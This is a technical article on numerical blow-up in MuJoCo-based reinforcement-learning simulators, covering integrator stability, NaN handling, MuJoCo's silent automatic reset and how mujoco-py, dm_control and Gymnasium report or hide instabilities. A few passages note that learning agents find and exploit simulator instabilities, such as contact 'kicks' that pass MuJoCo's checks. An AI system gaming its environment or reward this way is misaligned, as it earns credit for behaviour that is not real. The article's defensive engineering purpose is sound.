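# Numerical-instability guards in physics simulators used for reinforcement learning

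## Simulation steps, numerical blow-up and training episodes

A physics simulator is a program that calculates how bodies move under gravity, motors, joints and contacts. In reinforcement learning, a program (the agent) learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. Researchers train robot controllers this way in simulators because a simulated robot costs little and usually runs faster than real time. One popular simulator is MuJoCo (Multi-Joint dynamics with Contact). Its *Overview* describes it as a general-purpose engine that Google DeepMind acquired in 2021 and open-sourced in 2022.

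Physics simulations sometimes fail numerically, with positions and velocities growing without limit until they are no longer valid numbers. A guard checks for invalid or huge numbers and responds by issuing a warning, resetting the simulation, ending the training episode or halting the whole program. The response affects what the agent experiences and therefore what it learns. Understanding how requires some knowledge of numerical integration and a few training terms.

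### The physics step

MuJoCo advances a simulation with a function called `mj_step`, which has two main jobs according to MuJoCo's *Simulation*. It computes the acceleration at the present instant from the present state and motor commands, and it then integrates, meaning that it carries the state forward by a short fixed interval, the timestep h. That is one physics step. The acceleration comes from the equation of motion, which MuJoCo's *Computation* writes as

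M·a + c = τ + Jᵀf

M is the inertia of the joints and a is their acceleration. The term c combines gravity and the forces that arise from rotation, τ combines the forces applied by motors, springs and other sources, and Jᵀf is the force from contacts and joint limits. Solving for a gives the generalized acceleration, which has one number for each degree of freedom (each independent way the model can move, such as the bend of a knee). MuJoCo stores it as `qacc`. The same function also checks for values that are invalid or too large and resets the simulation if it finds one.

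For the integration, the basic method is semi-implicit Euler:

new velocity = old velocity + h × acceleration

new position = old position + h × new velocity

The second line uses the new velocity. If it used the old one (explicit Euler), an undamped spring would gain energy at every timestep, however short. MuJoCo does not offer explicit Euler. DART, an open-source engine for robotics and animation, also uses the semi-implicit scheme. According to its *Numerical Methods Primer*, DART updates the velocities, corrects them for contacts, and then updates the positions.

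Both engines treat acceleration as constant during each step, which is harmless as long as the forces change little in that time. MuJoCo's default timestep is 2 milliseconds, according to its *XML Reference*. A control step is one action by the agent, and it normally covers several physics steps with the same command. mjlab, a robot-learning library built on MuJoCo, runs these physics steps in an inner loop inside each environment step, according to its *Changelog*.

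### A spring that blows up

A 1 kg mass sliding without friction on a spring of stiffness 1,000,000 N/m has acceleration −ω²x at displacement x, where the angular frequency ω is the square root of stiffness over mass, here 1,000 rad/s. A real mass on this spring would oscillate forever with the same amplitude, once every 6.3 ms.

To see what semi-implicit Euler does with it, let u = h × velocity, the distance the mass would cover in one timestep at its present speed, and let s = (hω)². The two update lines become

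new u = −s·x + u

new x = (1 − s)·x + u

So each physics step multiplies the pair (x, u) by a matrix with rows (1 − s, 1) and (−s, 1). Its trace is 2 − s and its determinant is (1 − s) + s = 1. The eigenvalues λ, the factors by which the matrix stretches or shrinks the components of the motion, solve

λ² − (2 − s)λ + 1 = 0

and their product equals the determinant, 1. If s is below 4, they are a pair of complex numbers of absolute value 1, and the computed motion oscillates within fixed bounds. If s is above 4, both are real and negative, and since they multiply to 1, one of them must be larger than 1 in size. The boundary lies at hω = 2, which for this spring means a timestep of 2 ms. Exactly on the boundary both eigenvalues are −1 and errors still grow, in proportion to the number of steps, so the simulation is stable only below 2 ms. MuJoCo's default timestep sits right on the limit.

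MuJoCo's developers give the same limit in general form as roughly h < 2/ω_max, where h is the timestep and ω_max is the highest natural frequency in the model. One stiff part therefore limits the timestep for the whole robot.

Now lengthen the timestep to 2.5 ms. Then s = 6.25, the trace is −4.25, and the equation factors into (λ + 4)(λ + 0.25) = 0. The component with eigenvalue −0.25 dies away almost at once. The one with eigenvalue −4 quadruples and changes sign at every step, and the same goes for any rounding error that has a share in it. Suppose the mass starts at rest, 1 mm from its resting point:

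| Physics step | Position |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 mm |
| 1 | −5.25 mm |
| 2 | 21.3 mm |
| 3 | −85.3 mm |
| 4 | 341 mm |

A real mass would cross the centre after 1.6 ms and begin to slow down. In the simulation, the full initial force acts on the mass for 2.5 ms, so it overshoots to the far side, where the force is larger. In 10 ms its energy rises from 0.5 joules to about 73,000. This is divergence, the growth of numerical error until the simulated state is meaningless. MuJoCo's developers note that rising energy usually accompanies it. If a control step covers ten physics steps, the error grows by a factor of 4¹⁰, about a million, before the agent can act again, and a displacement of 1 mm becomes more than a kilometre.

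### Where stiffness comes from

Few robot models contain such a spring by design, but contacts are the most common source of an equivalent effect. The older way to simulate a contact is to let two bodies overlap slightly and push them apart with a spring and a damper, which requires very small timesteps. MuJoCo's developers attribute this to the force depending only on position and velocity. Because it doesn't account for whatever else is pushing on the bodies, every step introduces an error that the following steps have to correct.

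MuJoCo instead finds contact forces by solving an optimization problem, but each contact is still soft and behaves like a virtual spring and damper with a time constant. That constant should be at least twice the timestep, or the contact may become too stiff for the integrator. MuJoCo enforces this minimum unless the user switches the safeguard off. At the default damping, the rule works out to hω ≤ 0.5. This leaves less margin than the earlier limit of 2 suggests, because that limit was for a spring with no damper. With critical damping (just enough to prevent a bounce) calculated from the old velocity, the limit drops to about 0.83, since a damper can add energy to the simulation when the timestep is too long.

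The safeguard does not cover every case. If a model's bodies overlap at the start, the repulsive forces can make it fly apart, and MuJoCo's developers specifically warn that a shorter timestep may not fix this.

Motors can also introduce stiffness. A position servo pushes a joint toward a target with a force proportional to the distance, so it acts as a spring whose stiffness is the controller's gain. DART's developers point out that many gains that are stable at a timestep of 1/1000 s are unstable at 1/60 s. For a spring, the largest stable stiffness per unit of mass is 4/h², where h is the timestep, so it falls by a factor of about 280 between those two timesteps. A motor that applies a torque directly doesn't act as a spring, but a large enough torque can still cause problems by making a limb move too fast. A foot moving at 100 m/s travels 20 cm in a 2 ms step, and can be deep inside the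 floor before the simulator detects any contact. For this reason, DART's *Simulation Stability Checklist* lists limits on commands and forces as remedies, after a shorter timestep, lower stiffness and more damping.

Using a tiny timestep everywhere would slow training, because halving the timestep doubles the computation and training may take many millions of steps. MuJoCo's developers say that a rare divergence can be a sign of a well-tuned model, since a model tuned for speed uses the longest timestep that remains stable in ordinary use and will fail under extreme conditions. That is sensible advice for an engineer testing a known controller, but I would not rely on it for reinforcement learning, because an agent routinely produces extreme conditions.

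*DeepMind Control Suite* (Tassa, Doron and colleagues, 2018) introduces a set of benchmark tasks built on MuJoCo. It warns that learning agents are good at finding and exploiting instabilities. The team revised each task until the agents they ran on it no longer found any.

A better integrator can also move the limit. In September 2026 MuJoCo's developers added one called `discrete`, still under development, which evaluates spring forces at the end of the step instead of the beginning. For the 1 kg mass at 2.5 ms, its formula gives a shrinkage factor of 0.37 instead of a growth factor of 4. But the motion is less accurate, because a spring that should oscillate forever comes to rest within a few steps.

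### Infinity and NaN

If the simulation keeps running, the diverging spring's values become too large for the computer's number format. Double precision, the usual format for scientific computing, holds numbers up to about 1.8 × 10³⁰⁸, and the acceleration of the mass exceeds that after about 500 steps, or 1.3 seconds of simulated time. Single precision takes half the memory but only holds numbers up to about 3.4 × 10³⁸, which the acceleration exceeds after about 60 steps. A result too large for the format is called an overflow, and the processor stores it as Inf, a special value for infinity.

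One step later, the velocity is infinite in one direction. The position becomes infinite too, and the spring produces an infinite force in the opposite direction. Infinity minus infinity has no meaningful result, so the processor returns NaN ("not a number"). Most arithmetic on a NaN gives another NaN, so the mass has no valid position in any later step.

None of this necessarily stops the program. *Dealing with NaNs and infs*, a page in the manual for the Stable-Baselines3 library of learning algorithms, describes how such values spread unnoticed through training until they corrupt the whole model. A neural network computes weighted sums of its inputs, so a single NaN in an observation can turn the chosen action into NaN, and one in the training signal can spread to the network's weights. NumPy, the standard Python library for numerical arrays, can be set to raise an error on overflow or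 division by zero, but in Stable-Baselines3's example it still adds 1 to an existing NaN without raising an error.

A NaN can pass through a termination check unnoticed because every ordered comparison with NaN (`<`, `<=`, `>`, `>=`) is false. Training code for a walking robot often contains a line such as "end the episode if height is below 0.2", to catch a fall. If the height is NaN, the test is false and the episode continues. The test "end the episode unless height is at least 0.2" behaves identically for every ordinary number but also ends the episode on a NaN. Neither test catches a robot that has shot upward to a height of a kilometre, or of infinity. The order of arguments can also matter. In Python, `max(0, NaN)` returns 0 while `max(NaN, 0)` returns NaN, so a reward formula can produce an ordinary-looking number from a state that contains NaN.

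### Episodes and two kinds of reset

The agent's policy is its rule for choosing an action from what it observes. After each control step it receives a reward, a single number, and it tries to maximize the return, the sum of future rewards in which each further step counts for less:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99 and a reward of 1 at every step forever, the return is 100. The value of a state is the expected return from that state under the agent's policy, and most algorithms train a network to estimate it.

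A training episode can end by termination or truncation. Termination means that no further reward counts, as when a robot falls over, so the learner credits the last step with its reward r alone. Truncation means that something external, such as a time limit, ends the episode. The learner then credits the last step with r + γV, where V is the estimated value of the state reached, as if the episode had continued. Tassa and colleagues signal the difference through the discount on the final step, which is 0 for termination and 1 for truncation. Nearly all their tasks end by truncation after 1,000 steps.

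A new episode begins with an environment reset, in which the training environment usually picks a random starting state. Tassa and colleagues always vary the starting state so that agents cannot memorize one sequence of movements. An engine reset, by contrast, happens inside the physics engine and returns the model to its default state. MuJoCo's reset function puts the joints in their reference positions and sets velocities, controls and most other quantities to zero.

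Both layers have a switch called some version of "autoreset", which can cause confusion. In environment wrappers, the Python code between the simulator and the learner, autoreset is a convenience that starts the next episode without a separate call once the environment has declared the current one over. mjlab has always done this by default. When it does, the first observation of the new episode replaces the final observation of the old one. Since version 1.3.0 (April 2026), users can turn autoreset off to see that final observation.

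MuJoCo's own `autoreset` flag, which MuJoCo's *Changelog* dates to August 2024, controls whether the engine resets itself when it finds NaNs or infinities. The engine does not track episodes, so it resets without first signaling that one has ended. Unless a higher layer detects the reset and reports it, the learner sends an action and gets an observation of the robot back in its default pose, while the episode appears to be still running. Switching off the wrapper's autoreset does not prevent this silent reset.

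## MuJoCo's validity checks and automatic reset

The silent reset comes from three short functions inside `mj_step`, which compare the simulated positions, velocities and accelerations with one fixed limit. MuJoCo documents the order in which they run:

1. `mj_checkPos` examines the positions.
2. `mj_checkVel` examines the velocities.
3. `mj_forward` finds the contacts and forces and solves for the generalized acceleration.
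4. `mj_checkAcc` examines that acceleration.
5. The integrator advances the state by one timestep.

All three checks reject a number if it is NaN, above 10¹⁰ or below −10¹⁰. The limit is a constant, `mjMAXVAL`, in MuJoCo's header files, so users can't change it in a model file. The code detects NaN by testing whether the number differs from itself, which is true only of NaN. Infinity needs no separate test because it is outside the limits.

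| Check | Array it examines | Warning | Response by default |
|---|---|---|---|
| `mj_checkPos` | `qpos` (positions) | `BADQPOS` | Engine reset |
| `mj_checkVel` | `qvel` (velocities) | `BADQVEL` | Engine reset |
| `mj_checkAcc` | `qacc` (accelerations) | `BADQACC` | Engine reset, then a new forward pass |

Each check scans its array in order, stops at the first bad value, and reports that value's index in the warning. This index may not show where the problem began. The equation of motion couples a robot's joints, so a NaN at the wrist usually spreads to all of the robot's accelerations before `mj_checkAcc` runs. The warning then gives the index of the robot's lowest-numbered degree of freedom, often 0.

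When a simulation diverges, the warning is nearly always `BADQACC`. As long as every acceleration stays below 10¹⁰, a 2 ms timestep can add at most 2 × 10⁷ to a velocity, so a body starting from rest needs at least 500 physics steps, or one second of simulated time, to reach the velocity limit. A diverging simulation normally exceeds the acceleration limit long before that. The position and velocity checks mainly catch bad values that other code has written into the state, such as a NaN from a faulty environment reset.

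MuJoCo calls `mj_checkAcc` just before the integrator. The default integrator only multiplies and adds numbers that have passed a check, so its results may be absurd but they are finite. A training program that looks for NaNs in its observations will therefore rarely find one that the physics produced, because the engine has already replaced the state.

The checks don't cover every computation. MuJoCo's optional Runge-Kutta integrator evaluates the dynamics several times per physics step, but `mj_checkAcc` checks only the first evaluation. If a later one fails, the bad state remains until the next call to `mj_step`. A program that calls `mj_forward` on its own, as many do after placing a robot in its starting pose, runs none of the three checks.

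### After a failed check

Suppose that one acceleration is too large. In `engine_forward.c`, the source file that contains the checks, `mj_checkAcc` then does four things:

1. It raises the `BADQACC` warning.
2. It calls `mj_resetData`, which returns the simulation to its default state and clears all the warning counts.
3. It sets the count for `BADQACC` back to 1 and restores the index, so that a trace of the event remains.
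4. It calls `mj_forward` again to compute accelerations for the new state.

`mj_step` then continues to the integrator as usual. A failed position or velocity check triggers the same sequence without the extra forward pass, because the regular one runs later in the step.

The state at the end of the step is therefore one timestep past the default state. With a 2 ms timestep, the simulation clock reads 0.002, and a robot whose default pose is in mid-air has fallen 0.04 mm. The function returns no value, so the calling program must check the warning counts or the clock to detect a reset.

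`mj_checkAcc` does not check the recomputed acceleration. This is usually harmless, but if the default pose itself has a fault, such as two deeply overlapping bodies, the reset restores that fault. The simulation can then become unstable and reset repeatedly.

The reset also sets the motor commands to zero. If the training code writes the agent's action once for every ten physics steps and the reset happens in the third, the remaining steps run with a command of zero. A motor that applies torque directly then applies none, so the joint goes limp. A position servo instead drives the joint toward angle zero, which may be far from the agent's target.

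There are two exceptions. The first is a control callback, a user-supplied function that computes commands during the forward pass. It runs again after the reset and can fill in new commands. The second is splitting the physics step into `mj_step1` and `mj_step2`, which lets a controller use freshly computed quantities to choose a command. `mj_step1` checks position and velocity. If either check triggers a reset, the command survives because the controller writes it afterwards. `mj_step2` checks acceleration, and a reset there erases the command.

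### What the reset changes

The default state is the one in which the model's author defined the robot. `mj_resetData` copies the model's reference positions, an array called `qpos0`, into the current positions. It sets the clock, velocities, accelerations, applied forces and internal actuator states to zero, as the code in MuJoCo's *engine io* shows. It also sets commands to zero, except those that represent a 3D orientation. Since version 3.11.0 (July 2026), these return to "no rotation", because an orientation is stored as four numbers that cannot all be zero, according to MuJoCo's *Changelog*.

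MuJoCo's automatic reset has no access to the training code that picks random starting poses, so it always restores the model's reference pose. For a legged robot, this pose often has every joint angle at zero, which may mean straight legs and a body at an arbitrary height. Model authors commonly store a proper standing pose as a keyframe, a saved state within the model, but the automatic reset does not use MuJoCo's separate function for loading keyframes. The reset can therefore put an agent in a pose that no training episode starts from.

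The reset applies to the whole scene. If a robot arm is stacking blocks and one block becomes unstable, the arm and all the blocks return to their reference positions. Mocap bodies, which the user's program moves directly, are reset too. Some environments use a mocap body as a movable target. If the environment placed that target at random for the episode, the reset returns it to its position in the model file, which changes the task mid-episode. The engine also erases `userdata`, a block of memory where users can store anything, including a task's goal.

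MuJoCo's automatic reset leaves two kinds of information unchanged. The description of the robot (masses, friction, motor strengths) is in a separate structure, which `mj_resetData` only reads. If the training code has randomized the robot's mass for this episode, the robot keeps that mass. Variables in the Python environment also keep their values, including the number of control steps so far and any record of the robot's previous position, so they still describe the trajectory from before the reset.

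The reset also erases some of the evidence of instability. It zeroes the stored energy and the contact solver's statistics, and the new forward pass computes contacts for the default pose, so the robot looks normal to anyone who inspects the simulation after the step.

### Invalid commands

Bad numbers can also come from the agent. If a policy network outputs NaN, the environment passes it to the motors. MuJoCo handles this case separately, inside the forward pass, and raises a `BADCTRL` warning.

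DeepMind's *engine_forward_test.cc* (2021) tests this check on a model with two motors on the same sliding joint. One motor accepts any command, and the other clamps its commands to the range from −1 to 1. A command of ten times `mjMAXVAL` raises the warning on the unclamped motor but not on the clamped one, because MuJoCo clamps the command to 1 before checking it. A NaN raises the warning even on the clamped motor, because clamping relies on ordered comparisons, which leave the NaN unchanged.

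Unlike a bad state, a bad command doesn't trigger a reset. MuJoCo sets all the commands to zero for that forward pass, including the valid ones for other motors, and continues the simulation. It changes only a temporary copy, so the bad command stays in the control array and MuJoCo zeroes the commands again at every physics step until the environment replaces it.

This protects the simulation, but it can hide a broken agent. Suppose a policy network fails mid-run and returns NaN for every action. The robot collapses, or its servos pull it to angle zero, but the observations remain finite. The simulation runs as it would if the agent had chosen to do nothing. A program that checks only observations and rewards will miss the NaN, because it is in the actions.

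### Why the warning is easy to miss

MuJoCo treats an instability as a warning, the category for situations that are suspicious but not fatal. Unlike an error, a warning does not end the program by default. Each simulation's `mjData.warning` array has one entry per warning type, which stores the number of occurrences since the last reset and the index from the latest occurrence. MuJoCo prints a message only for the first occurrence of each type since the last reset.

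MuJoCo prints the `BADQACC` warning only when its count is 0. At the first instability the count is 0, so MuJoCo prints the message and raises the count to 1. The reset then clears the count, and `mj_checkAcc` sets it back to 1. At the second instability the count is already 1, so MuJoCo prints nothing. The count rises to 2, the reset clears it, and `mj_checkAcc` sets it to 1 again. An episode with a hundred such resets therefore produces one message and a final count of 1, the same as an episode with a single reset.

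The count therefore shows whether an instability has occurred, but not how often, and a later reset can erase it. If a velocity check fails later in the episode, its reset clears the `BADQACC` count and leaves only `BADQVEL`. When the episode ends, the environment usually prepares the next one by calling `mj_resetData`, which sets all the counts to zero. `BADCTRL` triggers no reset, so its count rises to 10 over ten physics steps with an invalid command.

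The message can appear again after an environment reset, so a simulation that becomes unstable in every episode still produces a long log. But the number of lines shows only roughly how many episodes had an instability, so a policy that triggers fifty automatic resets per episode looks no worse in the log than one that triggers a single reset.

The warning for a bad command begins "Nan, Inf or huge value in CTRL at ACTUATOR 0". The warning for a bad acceleration identifies the degree of freedom in the same way, and adds that the simulation is unstable and the simulated time. Neither warning identifies the episode or, when many simulations run in parallel, which one failed. By default, MuJoCo prints the warning to the console's error stream and writes it to `MUJOCO_LOG.TXT`. In a long training run, the console may belong to a worker process on another machine. Learning curves and other training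 statistics go elsewhere, so a researcher who follows a run through its reward graph will not see the warning.

A program can redirect these messages by installing a log handler, a function that receives them in place of the default output. Version 3.10.0 (June 2026) introduced the current interface, and MuJoCo has deprecated the older hook for warnings, `mju_user_warning`. A handler can stop a run at the first instability, and Python layers can turn the warning into an exception. But the engine still sends only the first message of each type, so a handler that counts messages will report too few instabilities.

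### Turning the automatic reset off

MuJoCo had no setting to prevent the reset until August 2024, when version 3.2.1 added the `autoreset` flag. The flag is on by default, and users can turn it off in the model file or by setting the `mjDSBL_AUTORESET` bit in the simulation options.

With the flag off, the checks still run and raise warnings, but the engine does not reset the state. If the acceleration is NaN, the integrator adds it to the velocity and then uses the velocity to update the position, so both are NaN by the end of the same physics step and stay NaN until other code resets the simulation. If the acceleration is huge but finite, the divergence continues. The displacement of the spring from the previous section, which quadruples at every step, would keep growing for more than a second of simulated time before it overflowed.

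Disabling the automatic reset helps training because it makes the failure visible in the observations. The environment can test for NaN and end the episode, and a researcher can see the last values before the failure, which the reset would have erased. The simulation also no longer jumps back to the default pose, so no transition in the training data joins two unrelated states.

With the automatic reset turned off, the environment needs its own working guard. As the previous section showed, a test such as "end the episode if height is below 0.2" lets a NaN through. The environment would then return NaNs for the rest of the episode, and one training update could destroy the network. Turning off the reset is therefore useful for people who have written a NaN-safe test, but dangerous for those who only want to get rid of unexplained resets. Testing only for NaN is also not enough, because the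 state may contain enormous finite numbers for hundreds of steps before the first NaN appears.

### What the threshold lets through

The limit of 10¹⁰ is far above any acceleration a robot can reach. An acceleration just below it passes the check, and at a timestep of 2 ms the integrator turns it into a speed of 2 × 10⁷ m/s, about 7% of the speed of light. In the same step, the body moves 4 × 10⁴ m, or 40 km. MuJoCo raises no warning, and the resulting position and velocity also pass their checks at the start of the next step.

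The diverging spring shows how long the engine takes to react. It carries a 1 kg mass, starts 1 mm from its resting point and runs at a timestep of 2.5 ms. Its acceleration is a million times its displacement (in SI units), so it reaches the limit when the mass is 10 km away:

| Physics steps completed | Simulated time | Position | Size of acceleration (m/s²) | Acceleration check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
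| 0 | 0 ms | 1 mm | 1.0 × 10³ | Passes |
| 4 | 10 ms | 341 mm | 3.4 × 10⁵ | Passes |
| 8 | 20 ms | 87 m | 8.7 × 10⁷ | Passes |
| 10 | 25 ms | 1.4 km | 1.4 × 10⁹ | Passes |
| 11 | 27.5 ms | −5.6 km | 5.6 × 10⁹ | Passes |
| 12 | 30 ms | 22 km | 2.2 × 10¹⁰ | Fails |

The simulation has been wrong since the first step, but the check fails only after the twelfth. Because the growth is exponential, a limit a thousand times lower would have stopped the spring only five steps earlier.

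The agent's observations depend on how these physics steps line up with its control steps. If each control step covers ten physics steps, the first control step ends with the mass 1.4 km away, and the environment computes an observation and a reward from that position without any warning. MuJoCo resets the simulation in the third physics step of the next control step. The mass returns to its resting point with no velocity and stays there because no force acts on it, so the agent observes positions of 1 mm, 1.4 km and exactly 0 in succession.

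If a control step covers twenty physics steps, the divergence and the reset both happen between two observations. The agent observes 1 mm and then 0. Both are ordinary values, so no test on the observations could detect the failure. A limit on the size of the numbers would help only if it ran inside the loop of physics steps.

The spring does at least reach the limit eventually. Many errors never do, because they last only a step or two. An example is the foot from the previous section, 20 cm inside the floor and moving at 100 m/s. MuJoCo's default contact behaves like a critically damped spring with a time constant of 0.02 s. Its damping corresponds to 2/0.02 = 100 per second, and its stiffness to 1/0.02² = 2,500 per second squared. The contact therefore pushes the foot back with an acceleration of roughly

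100 × 100 + 2,500 × 0.2 = 10,500 m/s²

This is about a thousand times the acceleration of gravity. It changes the foot's speed by 21 m/s in one 2 ms step and could throw a small robot into the air. But it is only about a millionth of the limit, and the acceleration returns to normal if the foot then leaves the floor, so every value passes MuJoCo's checks. An agent that learned to produce such kicks could do so in every episode without triggering a warning or reset.

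The high limit makes sense because MuJoCo is a general-purpose engine that does not prescribe units. In a model built in micrometres, 10¹⁰ corresponds to an acceleration of only 10,000 m/s². A limit strict enough to catch an implausible walking robot would also reset some valid simulations of other systems, discarding their state. False alarms are very unlikely at 10¹⁰, so a `BADQACC` warning is strong evidence of numerical failure, though the absence of a warning is only weak evidence that the physics was realistic.

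Someone who knows the robot can choose a much tighter limit. A real mass on this spring, released 1 mm from its resting point, would never move faster than 1 m/s. An environment that tested for speeds above 10 m/s after every physics step could have ended the episode after two steps, when the mass was 21 mm from its resting point.

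## How Python environments handle MuJoCo's warnings

Most reinforcement-learning code calls MuJoCo through a Python layer, which determines what the learner receives after an engine reset. Depending on the layer, the same reset can stop the program, end the episode or be treated as an ordinary control step.

### mujoco-py raises an exception

OpenAI's mujoco-py was the usual way to run MuJoCo from Python before the engine became open source. It installs a Python warning handler that raises a `MujocoException` containing the text of the MuJoCo warning.

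The exception cannot reach the training program straight away, because MuJoCo is compiled C code and calls the handler in the middle of a physics step. A C callback has no way to pass on a Python exception, as a code comment notes in a change by Million Integrals, in *Add option to override the mujoco error callback*. mujoco-py therefore works in stages:

1. Before calling MuJoCo, it empties a variable reserved for a saved exception.
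2. If MuJoCo issues a warning, the handler raises its exception and mujoco-py stores it in that variable.
3. MuJoCo finishes the call, including the engine reset if a validity check failed.
4. Back in Python, mujoco-py looks at the variable and raises whatever it finds there.

By stage 4, the unstable state has been overwritten, so a program that catches the exception and reads the joint positions will find the robot one timestep past its default pose.

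The environment's `step` function raises an exception instead of returning, so the agent receives no observation, no reward and no signal that the episode has ended for that control step. Unless other code catches the exception, training stops. This is a crude response to a rare divergence, but it makes the divergence hard to overlook. When many simulations run in parallel, one of them can stop the whole run.

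mujoco-py reacts in the same way to warnings that have nothing to do with invalid numbers. One of the project's tests places two boxes on a plane in a model with memory for a single contact, which triggers a warning about a full buffer. The test covers `ignore_mujoco_warnings`, a switch that lets the simulation continue. A program that uses this switch during training gets silent resets, so they were already possible with mujoco-py, but the user had to ask for them.

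MuJoCo's fatal errors were originally handled differently from its warnings. *Reraising mujoco error exceptions* (Million Integrals, 2019) extended the save-and-raise method to fatal errors, so that Python code could catch both.

### dm_control compares the warning counts

dm_control is DeepMind's Python library for control tasks, and it includes the Control Suite. It ignores the text of the warnings and reads the counts instead. Before it advances the simulation, it copies the array of warning counts. Afterwards it compares the two versions, and if any count has risen, it raises a `PhysicsError` with the names of the warnings. An invalid command from the agent therefore raises an exception too, although MuJoCo itself only replaces the command with zero and carries on.

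The standard dm_control environment makes this comparison once per control step. If a control step covers ten physics steps and the engine resets in the third, the remaining seven run from the default pose before Python raises the error. The error occurs before the environment computes the reward and observation, so the agent gets neither.

A `PhysicsError` does not end the episode. An internal flag makes the next call to `step` start a new episode, but the environment sets this flag only when an episode ends normally. If a training program catches the error and calls `step` again, the old episode continues from the default pose, and the failed control step does not count toward the time limit.

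dm_control may raise an exception for only the first instability of a given type in an episode. Each failed acceleration check leaves the `BADQACC` count at 1, so after a second failure dm_control compares 1 with 1, finds no increase and returns an ordinary observation.

Calling the environment's `reset` function after every `PhysicsError` fixes this by clearing the warning counts and starting a new episode. Turning off MuJoCo's automatic reset also makes the errors continue, because the counts then keep rising while the state is invalid.

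dm_control deliberately ignores a `PhysicsError` in one place. At the start of an episode it puts the model in its default pose, discards any error this causes, and lets the task choose the actual starting positions. This is useful for a scene whose default pose has too many overlapping objects but whose tasks always move them apart. It then runs a forward pass with the new positions, and a warning at that point does raise an exception. But a forward pass does not include MuJoCo's three validity checks, so a NaN in the starting positions can go unnoticed until the first physics step.

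When a user watches a trained policy in dm_control's viewer, the viewer catches the exception, stops the episode and displays the error message. A policy that crashes a training program can therefore look as if it only reached the end of an episode, unless the user reads the status panel.

### Options for suppressing the error or ending the episode

dm_control has two alternatives to stopping the program. The first is `suppress_physics_errors`, which writes the warning to a log instead of raising an exception. The environment then computes a reward and an observation from the state after the reset, and the episode continues with a discount of 1. For the learner this is a silent reset. The log is incomplete as well, because it depends on the same comparison of counts and so contains only the first instability of each type in an episode.

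The second option belongs to Composer, the part of dm_control for building scenes out of reusable robots, objects and terrains. Its environments accept a setting called `raise_exception_on_physics_error`. The default is true. With the setting at false, a divergence has these effects:

- The environment skips the rest of the physics steps in that control step. Composer compares the counts after every physics step, so it can stop at the one that failed.
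- The agent receives a reward of 0, whatever the task's reward formula would have given.
- The discount is 0 and the environment marks the step as the last of the episode, which makes this a termination.
- The observation comes from the state after the engine reset and shows the robot near its default pose.

The next call to `step` starts a new episode. The final observation is misleading, but most algorithms don't use it after a termination. This is the only response available in these Python layers that both keeps training running and includes the failure in the agent's experience. However, researchers have to know about the setting to benefit from it.

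The Control Suite also limits the damage from diverging simulations through its rewards, almost all of which Tassa and colleagues designed to lie between 0 and 1. In their running task for a two-legged cheetah, the reward rises in proportion to forward speed and stops rising at 10 m/s. If a diverging simulation moves the cheetah at 10 million m/s and still passes MuJoCo's acceleration check, it earns a reward of 1 for that control step, the same as a good runner.

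### Gymnasium does not read the counts

Gymnasium, the successor to OpenAI's Gym, provides a standard interface between environments and learning algorithms. Its `step` function returns an observation, a reward, two booleans for termination and truncation, and a dictionary of extra information. Its current MuJoCo tasks use the official Python bindings, a thin layer that MuJoCo's developers maintain over the C functions.

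For each control step, a Gymnasium task writes the agent's action into MuJoCo's control array, calls `mj_step` once with the number of physics steps as an argument, and then computes the observation and reward. The code shared by these tasks neither checks the warning counts before or after the call nor installs a handler for the messages, so MuJoCo prints any warning to the console and the task continues.

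dm_control now uses the same MuJoCo bindings as Gymnasium, a change that MuJoCo's documentation describes as largely transparent to dm_control's users. dm_control reads the warning counts through these bindings, and Gymnasium could do the same in a few lines.

Some Gymnasium tasks do test the state at the end of each control step. The purpose is mainly to end an episode when the robot falls, but several of the tests also catch a NaN:

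| Task | Condition for continuing | If the state is NaN | In the default pose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | All positions and velocities finite, torso height 0.2 to 1.0 | Terminates | Continues (height 0.75) |
| Hopper | Height above 0.7, lean within 0.2 rad, joint angles and all velocities between −100 and 100 | Terminates | Continues (height 1.25) |
| Walker2d | Height 0.8 to 2.0, lean within 1 rad | Terminates | Continues (height 1.25) |
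| Humanoid | Height 1.0 to 2.0 | Terminates | Continues (height 1.4) |
| InvertedPendulum | Observation finite, pole within 0.2 rad of upright | Terminates | Continues (upright) |
| InvertedDoublePendulum | Tip not at or below height 1 | Continues | Continues (height 1.2) |
| HalfCheetah, Swimmer, Reacher, Pusher, HumanoidStandup | No condition | Continues | Continues |

Ant tests explicitly for finite numbers. Hopper gets the same protection by requiring values to be within range limits, a test that a NaN fails. InvertedDoublePendulum instead tests for the failure condition, ending the episode if the tip is at or below height 1. A NaN fails that test too, so the episode continues.

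None of these tests can detect an engine reset, as the last column shows. MuJoCo's automatic reset returns the robot to the model's default pose. The tasks start every episode near that pose, with a little random noise, so each test has to accept it or episodes would end immediately.

The environments' termination tests are useful when a control step ends while the simulation is diverging but hasn't yet reached MuJoCo's own limit of 10¹⁰. Hopper's velocity limit of 100 is far stricter, so it would end the episode at the end of that control step. Ant would end the episode if the error threw its torso above 1 m, but not if the torso stayed in range while a leg spun at a million radians per second. HalfCheetah would return the enormous values to the agent as an ordinary observation.

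An explicit NaN test is also slightly useful when the automatic reset is on. Ant and Hopper use the Runge-Kutta integrator, and MuJoCo does not check the integrator's later evaluations. If one of these produces a NaN in the last physics step of a control step, the state still contains the NaN when the task runs its test.

With the automatic reset off, the NaN column of the table applies in more cases. Ant and Hopper would terminate at the first invalid state, but HalfCheetah would keep returning NaN observations and rewards until its limit of 1,000 control steps.

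By default, Gymnasium wraps new environments in a generic checker. The checker warns if a reward is NaN or infinite, but it examines only the first control step after the program creates the environment, so it misses divergences later in training.

A NaN in the agent's action, such as one from a broken policy network, is somewhat easier to notice. To discourage wasteful movement, HalfCheetah subtracts a control cost that depends on the squares of the action's components from the reward. Gymnasium computes this cost from the original action, so the reward becomes NaN even though the observation stays finite.

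### A reset in the middle of a control step

HalfCheetah shows the whole sequence. One control step covers five physics steps of 10 ms each. Suppose that the robot is 12 m from its starting point when the simulation begins to diverge, and that the acceleration exceeds MuJoCo's limit in the third physics step:

| Physics step | Command during integration | State afterwards | Clock |
|---|---|---|---|
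| 1 | Agent's action | Diverging | 12.01 s |
| 2 | Agent's action | Diverging | 12.02 s |
| 3 | Zero, after the engine reset | Default pose, 1 mm lower | 0.01 s |
| 4 | Zero | Default pose, 3 mm lower | 0.02 s |
| 5 | Zero | Default pose, 6 mm lower | 0.03 s |

In this example, the clock was at 12 s when the control step began. The reset erases the agent's action, so the model receives no control signals during the last three physics steps. MuJoCo calls this motion passive dynamics. HalfCheetah's feet are a few centimetres above the floor in the default pose, so the robot falls freely with its joints at zero.

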